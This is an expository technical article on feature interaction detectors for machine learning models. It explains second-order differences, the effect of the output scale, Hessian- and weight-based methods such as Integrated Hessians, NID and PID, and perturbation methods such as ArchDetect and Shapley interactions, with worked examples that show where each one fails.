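# Testing feature interaction detectors against known answers, and why they disagree

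## What it means for two features to interact

In machine learning, a feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age, a word in a film review or a patch of an image. Two or more features interact when their joint effect on an output can't be reproduced by a sum of functions that each leave out one of those features. A common example is the phrase "not good", which appears in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021). The word "good" raises a sentiment score in most reviews but lowers it straight after "not", so its effect depends on another word.

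Statisticians studied interactions long before neural networks existed. The same survey starts its timeline in 1843 with John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, who ran factorial experiments (ones that observe every combination of the factors' levels) at the Rothamsted agricultural station. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs give information about interactions, and developed the two-way analysis of variance to test for them. A neural network or an ensemble of decision trees can learn interactions that nobody specified, and its users may want to know which ones. A feature interaction detector is a procedure that takes a trained model and gives every pair of inputs an interaction score, or returns a list of interacting pairs. Researchers test detectors on formulas whose interacting pairs they know, and on models trained to contain a deliberately planted interaction. Both kinds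 of test need a definition exact enough to settle whether any given pair interacts.

### Additive and non-additive predictions

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives two small tables of predictions that differ in a single cell. They appear side by side below, with the effect of raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 in the bottom row.

| | Additive: $x_1=1$ | $x_1=2$ | $x_1=3$ | One cell changed: $x_1=1$ | $x_1=2$ | $x_1=3$ |
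|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | 100 | 90 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| $x_2=1$ | 120 | 110 | 90 | 120 | 110 | 130 |
| Effect of $x_2$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Every prediction in the additive table is 100, plus a number that depends only on $x_1$ (0, −10 or −30), plus a number that depends only on $x_2$ (0 or 20). The effect of $x_1$ is nonlinear, since the first step lowers the prediction by 10 and the second by 20, but nonlinearity in one feature is not an interaction. After the change to one cell, no such numbers exist, because the two $x_2$ numbers would have to differ by 20 in the columns for $x_1=1$ and $x_1=2$ but by 60 in the column for $x_1=3$.

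With more than two features the definition keeps the same form. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, define a function $f$ as having no interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ if

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) + h(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus j}),$$

where $g$ may use every feature except $x_i$, and $h$ every feature except $x_j$. If no such $g$ and $h$ exist, the pair interacts. In their example $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$, the pairs (1,2) and (1,3) interact and (2,3) does not, though all three features matter to the output. Multiplication is only one way to get an interaction. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, has one too, and ReLU is a very common building block of neural networks.

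Interaction is different from correlation. Sorokina and colleagues stress the distinction because some authors use "interaction" for any dependence between variables. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but a model may still add their effects, in which case they don't interact.

### The second-order difference

Nobody can search through all possible $g$ and $h$, so in practice one needs arithmetic on predictions. Choose a value of interest for each feature of the pair, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a baseline for each, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The baseline is the value that replaces a feature when it counts as absent: a blank for a word, say, or black for a pixel. Write $z$ for the context, the values that all other features hold meanwhile. The second-order difference is the prediction with both features present, minus the one with only the first, minus the one with only the second, plus the one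 with neither:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(a_1,a_2,z) - f(a_1,b_2,z) - f(b_1,a_2,z) + f(b_1,b_2,z).$$

In the additive table, with baselines $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ and values of interest $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, this comes to $90-70-120+100=0$. In the changed table, it comes to $130-70-120+100=40$.

It works because a function that ignores $x_1$ has the same value in the first and third terms, which carry opposite signs, and likewise in the other two. A function that ignores $x_2$ cancels in the same manner. So without an interaction the difference is always zero. The converse holds as well. If $\Delta_{12}$ is zero for every choice of values and every context, then moving terms across gives

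$$f(x_1,x_2,z) = f(x_1,b_2,z) + f(b_1,x_2,z) - f(b_1,b_2,z),$$

and here the first term on the right leaves out $x_2$ while the other two leave out $x_1$, exactly as the definition requires. The words "every choice" matter. Between $x_1=1$ and $x_1=2$ in the changed table, the difference is $110-90-120+100=0$, though the pair interacts. A single non-zero value proves an interaction; a single zero proves very little.

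For small steps the second-order difference turns into a derivative, a connection that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, work out from the corners of a rectangle. Let $a_1=b_1+h_1$ and $a_2=b_2+h_2$. Dividing $f(a_1,a_2,z)-f(b_1,a_2,z)$ by $h_1$ gives approximately the slope in $x_1$ when the second feature is present. The remaining two terms give the slope in $x_1$ when it is absent. Subtract one slope from the other, divide by $h_2$, and as both steps shrink the result becomes the mixed partial derivative:

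$$\frac{\Delta_{12}}{h_1h_2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}.$$

The mixed partial derivative measures how fast the slope in one feature changes as the other moves. For $x_1x_2$ it equals 1 everywhere. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ it is zero on either side of the line $x_1+x_2=0$ and undefined on it, so it fails to detect the interaction. A second-order difference with a large enough step does detect it. With baselines of −1 and values of 1, the difference is $2-0-0+0=2$.

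The size of an interaction can depend on the values of the other features. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with baselines of 0 and values of 1. The second-order difference for (1,2) is $x_3$, so it is 1 when the third feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If each of $p$ features can take its actual value or its baseline, a pair has $2^{p-2}$ contexts, over a thousand for 12 features, and no detector can check them all in a large model. An obvious solution is to average over contexts, as Gao and Sun do in their definition. They call a pair interacting when its partial dependence (the model's average prediction when one fixes the pair and lets the other features vary as in the data) is not additive. But if $x_3$ is −1 as often as +1, independently of the pair, then $x_1x_2x_3$ averages to zero for every $x_1$ and $x_2$. The pair (1,2) then does not interact under the averaged definition, even though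 it does under the definition of Sorokina and colleagues.

### Main effects and higher-order interactions

A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one input alone. In $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_1x_2$, it is natural to take the first two terms as main effects and the product as the interaction, but the same function can be divided in other ways. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, which equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)-1$, a form with no separate main effects. The paper also writes logical AND and OR, for inputs of 0 and 1, as main effects plus a multiple of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is 1. The multiple is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, so two interactions that look quite different differ only in sign.

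A model's output can be divided into main effects and interactions in more than one way, so choosing a division requires a convention. Lengerich and colleagues recommend the functional ANOVA, which assigns to main effects all the variation they can explain and leaves an interaction term that averages to zero along each feature. These averages depend on how often each combination of inputs occurs, so the convention also requires a data distribution. When they applied it to models that imitate COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions, the choice of distribution changed the size of the main effects and occasionally their sign.

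How one divides the main effects does not affect whether a pair of features interacts, because main effects cancel out of the second-order difference. It does affect how large the interaction looks relative to the main effects, and many detectors report a measure of this relative size.

Higher-order interactions involve three or more features at once. A set of $k$ features has a $k$-way interaction if $f$ cannot be written as a sum of $k$ functions that each leave out a different member of the set. Sorokina and colleagues contrast $x_1^{x_2+x_3}$, which has a three-way interaction, with $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3$, in which every pair interacts but there is no three-way interaction, because each term leaves out one feature. A third-order difference can distinguish such cases. It is the second-order difference of features 1 and 2 with the third feature present, minus the same difference with the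 third feature absent. With baselines of 0 and values of 1, it is $1-1=0$ for the sum of products and $1-0=1$ for $x_1x_2x_3$.

If three features interact, so does each pair of them. If one pair, say (1,2), did not interact, $f$ would be a sum of one function without $x_1$ and another without $x_2$. A sum of functions that each leave out one of the three features has no three-way interaction. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit the observation to Giles Hooker, use it to save work. They first find the interacting pairs, then examine only the triples in which all three pairs interact. The observation also means that a test of pairs can include higher-order terms. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, count a term such as $x_1x_2x_3$ as three true pairs.

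### The scale of the output

For positive inputs, $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1+\log x_2$, has none, even though taking the logarithm preserves the order of the outputs. The same thing happens in noisy data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which $y$ is the exponential of $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, and fits a regression with a product term. The product term's coefficient is significant when the outcome is $y$ but not when it is $\log y$ (−0.018, p = 0.57).

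The problem comes up constantly with classifiers, because they produce a score and then convert it into a probability. A logistic model adds up the features' contributions to get the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and an S-shaped curve converts the log-odds into the probability $p$. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −4 | 0.018 |
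| First only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second-order difference | 0 | 0.280 |

The model is additive in its log-odds but has a sizeable interaction in its probabilities. If a third feature adds another 4 to the log-odds throughout, the difference in log-odds stays at zero, while the difference in probabilities becomes −0.280. Norton, Wang and Ai show in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that, for a logistic model with no product term, the mixed derivative of the probability is $\beta_1\beta_2\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the two features' coefficients. The derivative therefore changes sign where $p$ crosses one half. Norton and colleagues also cite a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles with interaction terms in nonlinear models between 1980 and 2000, none of which interpreted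 the coefficient correctly.

The purpose of a study may determine which scale is the right one. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which, relative to unexposed people who did not smoke, the risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 for people with both exposures. If the risks added, the last figure should be 30.9, and the gap is within statistical error. If they multiplied, it should be 221.3. One can therefore report no interaction on the additive scale, or a strong negative one on the multiplicative scale, and Berrington de González and Cox remark that biological knowledge seldom settles the choice. In this study, the investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. The additive scale is the relevant one because that question is about numbers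 of cases.

The lecture notes *Interaction 2023* (2023) state that two factors that both have an effect must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. To see why, let $p_{00}$ be the risk with neither factor, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the risks with one, and $p_{11}$ the risk with both. If there is no interaction on either scale, then $p_{11}=p_{10}+p_{01}-p_{00}$ and $p_{11}p_{00}=p_{10}p_{01}$. Together these give $(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})=0$, so one of the factors has no effect.

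Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used for the outcome, but a reversal, where one feature's effect changes direction depending on the other, remains an interaction under any increasing transformation of that scale. Such a transformation preserves order, so it cannot turn a higher risk into a lower one. Berrington de González and Cox describe a reversal in a cohort of British women. One type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67).

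Anyone writing the answer key for a test must first choose the scale for the model's output. Gao and Sun use the log-rate or log-odds, and Tsang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use the raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. A detector that uses probabilities from the logistic model above would correctly report the pair as interacting, but that report would count as an error under an answer key based on log-odds.

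### Why detectors need a known answer

Anyone can check by hand whether two features interact in a short formula. A trained network is also a formula, but it has too many weights for anyone to read the interacting pairs off it, and the process that produced real data is usually unknown too. Sorokina and colleagues faced this problem with records of bird abundance. Their detector reported a strong interaction between time and location, which they explained by an eye disease that was spreading from the northeastern United States and reached different regions in different years. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show how many interacting pairs the detector missed. To count those, they used synthetic data, where they knew the true interactions.

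The interactions in the generating function (the known formula that produced the test data) can differ from those in the fitted model (the network or tree ensemble trained on those data), and a detector run on the model measures only the model's interactions. Gao and Sun point out that training picks up noise along with the signal, so almost every pair of features interacts at least slightly in a fitted model, even one trained on data without any interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that one long-established detector put only true pairs at the top of its ranking when it scored the generating function, but its precision fell to 0.15 on a neural network.

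## Computing scores from derivatives and from network weights

Given a network's weights, some detectors differentiate its output and others inspect the weights directly. Neither kind has to try contexts one by one. Each detector sometimes misses an interaction or reports one that doesn't exist, and many of these errors occur in functions small enough to check by hand.

### The Hessian at one input

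The Hessian of a function is the table of all its second derivatives. Its entry for row $i$ and column $j$ is the mixed partial derivative of that pair. The simplest derivative detector takes a model $f$ and a single input $x$, with no baseline, and squares the entry:

$$\omega_{ij}(x)=\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right]^2.$$

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the square because squaring discards the sign. With the square, two words that reinforce each other would get the same score as two that weaken each other.

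For $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$, the Hessian entry equals $\beta_{12}$ everywhere. For other kinds of interaction, it varies from point to point, as *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) points out, so its value at one input describes the interaction only near that input.

Automatic differentiation, which software also uses to train networks, computes one row of the Hessian in a small multiple of the time needed for a gradient. The full Hessian for $p$ features takes about $p$ times as long as one row, which is fast for a table of patient records but slow for text. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, left the Hessian out of their test on the language model RoBERTa because it required too much computation. RoBERTa's base version receives each word as 768 numbers, so a sentence of 14 words has over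 10,000 inputs and a Hessian of more than 100 million entries.

A worse problem is saturation, where the output has levelled off. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network for exclusive-or, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so every Hessian entry there is zero even though the two features interact strongly.

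Averaging over the data can give one score for the whole model. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) defines interaction strength as the expected square of the mixed derivative. Squaring before averaging keeps positive and negative values from canceling. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_3$ equal to −1 as often as +1, the mixed derivative for the pair (1,2) averages to zero, but its square averages to 1.

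Some authors call an average of this kind the Expected Hessian. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* introduces the Group Expected Hessian, which divides the inputs into clusters and averages within each, so that opposite signs in different regions need not cancel. The method uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for its weights, so each score comes with a measure of uncertainty. In their 2021 survey, Tsang and colleagues question whether current methods can train such networks accurately enough. No average solves the exclusive-or problem, because the derivatives at all four inputs are zero.

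Jumelet and Zuidema also try Hessian times input, by analogy with the common practice of multiplying a gradient by the input. The score for a pair is $x_ix_j\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. For the function $x_1x_2$, this equals the second-order difference from a baseline of zero. But the score is still zero at a saturated point, and it is also zero whenever either feature is zero.

### Integrated Hessians

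Janizek and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting derivatives along the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Their starting point is Integrated Gradients, an older method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all features move together in a straight line from baseline to input. The shares add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Since $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the input, one can apply the same method to it and ask how much feature $j$ contributes to the share of feature $i$. Differentiating $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$ brings out a factor $\alpha$ by the chain rule, and the second path, with its own variable $\beta$, brings out another. For $i\neq j$ the result is

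$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

This is the Integrated Hessians score. Each feature also has a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ of its own, and all the terms again add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. This property, which Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness, gives the scores a scale that raw Hessian entries lack.

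However, these scores are on a different scale from second-order differences. For $f=x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1,1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{12}=\Gamma_{21}=¼$. The other half of the output goes to $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, even though neither feature has any effect while the other is at its baseline. This doesn't matter for ranking pairs within a sum of simple products, but it does matter to anyone comparing the scores with an answer key built from second-order differences.

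Integrated Hessians works as intended on exclusive-or. Integrated Gradients gives the same result whether both inputs are on or both are off, because the output equals its baseline value in both cases. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases because the path from (0,0) to (1,1) leaves the flat corner and crosses the region where the output changes, and the resulting $\Gamma_{12}$ is negative.

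It can still miss interactions. A feature whose value equals its baseline scores zero with every other feature, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. Derivatives of opposite sign can also cancel along the path. For $x_1x_2-x_1^2x_2^2$, again from zero to (1,1), the mixed derivative is $1-4x_1x_2$, which is positive near the baseline and negative near the input, and the score is ¼ − ¼ = 0.

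In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integrals, and each point requires computing a Hessian. Janizek and colleagues timed their method with up to 500 features. It was slower than its competitors when there were few features, but with many features it was faster than methods that run the network separately for every pair, because a graphics processor can compute the Hessian's entries in parallel.

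Where no single baseline is natural, they average the score over baselines drawn from the training data and call the result Expected Hessians. This score explains one input relative to many baselines, so it differs from the Expected Hessian above, which averages the Hessian over many inputs and uses no baseline.

### Replacing ReLU by softplus

None of these formulas works directly on a ReLU network, for the same reason that the mixed derivative misses the interaction in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its inputs, so its second derivatives are zero. Units switch only on boundaries with zero volume, where the derivative doesn't exist. The Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere, and averaging it over data, random noise or a typical path also gives zero. All the interactions of a ReLU network come from the kinks at those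 boundaries.

The usual remedy is to replace every ReLU in the trained network by softplus,

$$s_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

and keep the weights as they are. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the path variable.) Softplus rounds off the kink, more tightly as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative is a bump of height $\beta/4$ centred on the kink, with a width proportional to $1/\beta$.

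Using softplus changes the network, though its predictions can be very close to the original's. For a single unit the two functions differ by at most $0.69/\beta$, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by Dombrowski and others that the swap barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. Second derivatives, however, do not stay close. As $\beta$ grows, the Hessian goes to zero at nearly every input and to infinity at the kinks, so no setting of $\beta$ recovers a true Hessian of the original network. Instead, $\beta$ determines how close to a kink an input must be for the Hessian to show an interaction.

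Integrated Hessians depends less on this choice. The area under the bump is 1 for every $\beta$, so where the path crosses a kink partway, the score approaches a finite value as $\beta$ grows. A larger $\beta$ requires more closely spaced points along the path, because the bump narrows and a sum over widely spaced points can miss it. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues bound the number of points needed by a multiple of $p\beta^2/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error.

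One can also train with softplus from the start, so that the model being explained is the one that was trained. However, a softplus network may learn different interactions from the ReLU network used in practice.

Torop and colleagues object that softplus smooths every internal unit separately, which makes the effect on the output hard to predict. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to memorise a function of two features whose mixed derivative is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. A method that weights the area around the origin evenly should give the average, 2.5. The softplus Hessian gave 2.5 only in a narrow range of $\beta$, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000.

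Their own method, SmoothHess, smooths the output instead. It averages $f$ over Gaussian noise $\delta$ around the input and takes the Hessian of that average. When the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, this equals

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x+\delta)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

A pair has a positive score if the slope in $x_j$ tends to be higher when the noise has pushed $x_i$ up. The formula uses only gradients of the unmodified ReLU network, one for each noise sample. On the four-quadrant function, the method gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest amounts of noise. The score is still for a smoothed function, but $\sigma$ is easier to choose and report than $\beta$ because it is a distance in the input space.

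### H-Sets

Smoothed Hessians are still used for image classifiers, where a feature is a pixel. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find groups of interacting pixels. The method first divides the image into segments with Segment Anything, a separate image model, and picks the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients value in a segment. It then computes the second derivatives of one class's raw score with respect to this seed pixel and each other pixel, and adds the pixels whose derivative exceeds a threshold to the group. If the group is still below its maximum size, the pixel that interacts most strongly with the seed becomes the next seed. By default, the method returns five groups. It computes only the seeds' rows of the Hessian, which avoids computing the full matrix.

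Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns, and used another smooth approximation of ReLU, built from $\sqrt{z^2+\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. They also warn that Hessian entries are too small where the output is saturated, so they use the Hessian only to choose the groups and compute each group's importance from gradients along a path. This keeps the importance values from being too small for the same reason, but a pair in a saturated region can still fall below the threshold and be left out of the groups.

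Two features of the procedure would matter in a test against known answers. The threshold applies to the signed entry, not its absolute value, so pixels that weaken each other don't qualify, however strongly they interact. The procedure also compares each new pixel with a seed, not with the rest of the group. Mehrotra and colleagues justify the merging by the rule that every pair within a higher-order interaction also interacts, but every pair in a group can interact without a higher-order interaction, as in the earlier example $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3$.

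### Neural Interaction Detection

Derivatives depend on the input at which they are evaluated. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, avoid this by using only the weights. Their detector, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), relies on the observation that two features can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit. The output of a feedforward network is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If each of those units depended on at most one of the two features, the output would be the sum of a function without $x_i$ and a function without $x_j$, so by definition the features would not interact.

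In an ordinary network nearly all weights are non-zero, so every pair meets at some unit, and NID has to measure how strongly. It considers only the first hidden layer, mainly for speed. The influence of first-layer unit $s$ is the sum, over all paths from that unit to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. In matrix form,

$$\mathbf{z}=|\mathbf{w}^y|^\top\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\cdots|\mathbf{W}^{(2)}|,$$

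where $\mathbf{W}^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights into hidden layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\mathbf{w}^y$ holds the output weights. This number is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit. The score of a pair is

$$\omega_{ij}=\sum_s z_s\,\min\!\left(|W^{(1)}_{si}|,\,|W^{(1)}_{sj}|\right).$$

The score uses the minimum because a unit with one large and one tiny incoming weight depends almost entirely on one feature. To support this choice, Tsang and colleagues fit the best quadratic function to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2)$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ each between −1 and 1. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is the smaller of $|\alpha_1|$ and $|\alpha_2|$, times a factor that always lies between 0.6 and 0.75.

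Consider a network with three features and two units in each of two hidden layers, with no biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_2+3x_3),$$
$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2),\qquad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2),\qquad y=3g_1+2g_2.$$

Unit $h_1$ reaches the output only through $g_1$, so its influence is $1\times3=3$. Unit $h_2$ reaches it through both, so its influence is $1\times3+1\times2=5$.

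| Unit | Influence | Weights from $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Pair (1,2) | Pair (2,3) | Pair (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 5 | 0, 0.1, 3 | 0 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| NID score | | | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The computation needs no data or predictions. For 10 features (45 pairs) and 140 first-layer units, a size that Tsang and colleagues used, it computes one chain of matrix products and then takes 45 × 140 = 6,300 minima.

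The zero for the pair (1,3) is wrong. The two features share no first-layer unit, but their effects combine at $g_1$. With $x_2=0$, baselines of 0 and values of 1, the output is 6 when either or both features are present and 0 when neither is, so the second-order difference is $6-6-6+0=-6$. Tsang and colleagues found the first layer sufficient in their experiments and left later layers to future work. In a wide trained network, most pairs share at least some first-layer units, so an exact zero is unlikely, but the score can still be too low.

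NID can also give a positive score to features that don't interact. Biases do not appear in its formula, so a unit that is on for every input in the data, and is therefore linear there, counts as much as one that switches on and off. The absolute values also hide cancellation. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ equals $x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction, yet its NID score is 2. The same function written with separate units for $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a score of 0. Janizek and colleagues raise the general objection that two networks that give identical predictions for every input can get different NID scores. Derivative scores of the unmodified network don't have this defect, but replacing its ReLUs with softplus brings it back. Tsang and colleagues give an example of cancellation between units in their own paper. They consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained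 network, but approximate cancellation is enough to inflate a score.

### Why NID needs a sparsity penalty

Training starts from small random weights, and ordinary training doesn't remove the useless ones. Many weak connections can remain even though their effects roughly cancel in the output. NID adds up the absolute values of their weights, so a pair that doesn't interact can get a substantial score from dozens of units. Tsang and colleagues therefore train with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the training loss. A connection then remains only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. For their synthetic functions, they used validation data to choose a multiple between 0.000005 and 0.0005.

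Other penalties worked about as well in the paper's comparison, including L2, which shrinks weights without making them exactly zero. The comparison did not include a network without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

The L1 penalty can favour a network that mixes main effects. In the example of $x_1+x_2$, the absolute weights sum to 6 in the version with shared units and 8 in the version with separate units, so the network with the false interaction has the lower penalty. This is one reason Tsang and colleagues also offer a variant with separate small networks for main effects.

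NID is therefore less suited to a network that someone else has already trained without a penalty. It also requires a plain feedforward architecture, as Janizek and colleagues note, which rules out the attention layers of language models. Integrated Hessians works on any twice-differentiable model.

### Persistence Interaction Detection

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, also use shared hidden units but measure connection strength differently. Persistence Interaction Detection (PID) divides all absolute weights by the largest one, then lowers a threshold from 1 to 0, adding each connection when the threshold reaches its weight. For a given first-layer unit, a set of features is "born" at the threshold where all its members connect to the unit and the unit connects to the output. It "dies" when another feature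 joins. The gap between these two thresholds is the set's persistence. PID squares each set's persistence, sums the squares over units, and scores a pair by combining all the sets that contain it.

In PID, a set's birth thus depends on the weakest connection it needs, whereas NID multiplies weights along each path and adds up the paths. PID takes more computation, in proportion to the number of weights times the number of features times the number of first-layer units. It also loses a useful property of NID. If one doubles a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function and the NID score stays the same, but the PID thresholds can change.

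Liu and colleagues prove that if no scaled weight changes by more than $\delta$, the score of any set found both before and after the change differs by at most $12N\delta$, where $N$ is the number of first-layer units. No score can exceed $N$, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches one twelfth. It also covers only changes to the weights of an existing network. When Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty used in training, they found that both PID and NID were sensitive to it.

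## Computing scores by altering inputs and by decomposing predictions

A detector that needs only predictions works on any model, including tree ensembles, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and networks whose weights are secret. Such detectors replace some input values, run the model again and compare the predictions. Their scores depend on the contexts tested (the values of the other features) and on what replaces an absent feature.

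### ArchDetect

In the 2020 paper that links the second-order difference to the mixed derivative, Tsang and colleagues also introduce ArchDetect, a detector for interactions in a single prediction. It takes an input $x^*$ and a baseline $x'$. For a pair of features and a context $z$, the score is the squared second-order difference,

$$\omega_{ij}(z)=\left[\frac{\Delta_{ij}(z)}{h_ih_j}\right]^2,$$

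where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the distances between each feature's actual value and its baseline. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set both distances to 1. A thorough search would average this score over all $2^{p-2}$ contexts. ArchDetect uses only two. In one, all other features have their actual values, and in the other they are all at the baseline:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\left[\omega_{ij}(x^*)+\omega_{ij}(x')\right].$$

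Both contexts are needed. Suppose an image classifier gives a high score for "cat" only when an ear, a nose and fur are all visible. The ear and nose then interact only when the fur is present, so only the first context reveals the interaction. If instead any one of the three is enough for a high score, the ear and nose interact only when the fur is absent, so only the second context reveals it.

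Tsang and colleagues skip the other contexts by assuming that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of actual and baseline values. Mixtures of three features cause no trouble because, once the pair is fixed, only one feature remains and the two contexts cover both of its values. With four features, ArchDetect can fail. For example, the function $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, with actual values of 1 and baselines of 0, equals 1 only when features 1 and 2 are present and 3 and 4 are absent. All six pairs interact, but ArchDetect scores four of them zero. For the pair (1,3), the second-order difference is $-x_2(1-x_4)$, which is zero when features 2 and 4 are both present or both absent.

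The assumption is plausible for text, where the baseline is a meaningless placeholder that is unlikely to interact with particular words. It is less plausible for a table of patient records, where the baseline might be an average blood pressure, which is as meaningful an input as any other value.

Tsang and colleagues tested the assumption by adding random contexts one at a time and checking how much the list of top-ranked pairs changed. They used BERT, a language model trained to classify sentiment, and ResNet152, an image classifier. The second context changed the list a great deal, and later ones changed it much less. This only weakly supports the assumption, because each new context makes up a smaller share of the average, so the list would settle down somewhat anyway.

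Many of the predictions are used for several pairs, so scoring all pairs takes only $p^2+p+2$ predictions. A sentence of 14 words needs 212, compared with $2^{14}=16{,}384$ for all combinations of present and absent words. For images, Tsang and colleagues first group the pixels into segments, because even a quadratic number of predictions would be too many for single pixels.

ArchDetect can also merge overlapping pairs into larger groups. In the four-feature example, it would return {1,2} and {3,4} as separate groups, even though all four features interact. It would merge the two pairs in $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ into one group of three, although this function has no three-way interaction.

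### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index uses every context. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the features in the set $S$ are present and all others are absent. The Shapley value of one feature is the average change in $v$ when that feature joins the ones before it in a random ordering. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, credit the version for pairs to Owen and its extension to larger sets to Grabisch and Roubens. For a pair it is

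$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $p$ features and $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ is the second-order difference when exactly the features in $T$ are present among the others. One obtains these weights by treating the pair as a single player, shuffling it with the rest and taking whatever comes before it as the context. Every context size from 0 to $p-2$ therefore has the same total weight.

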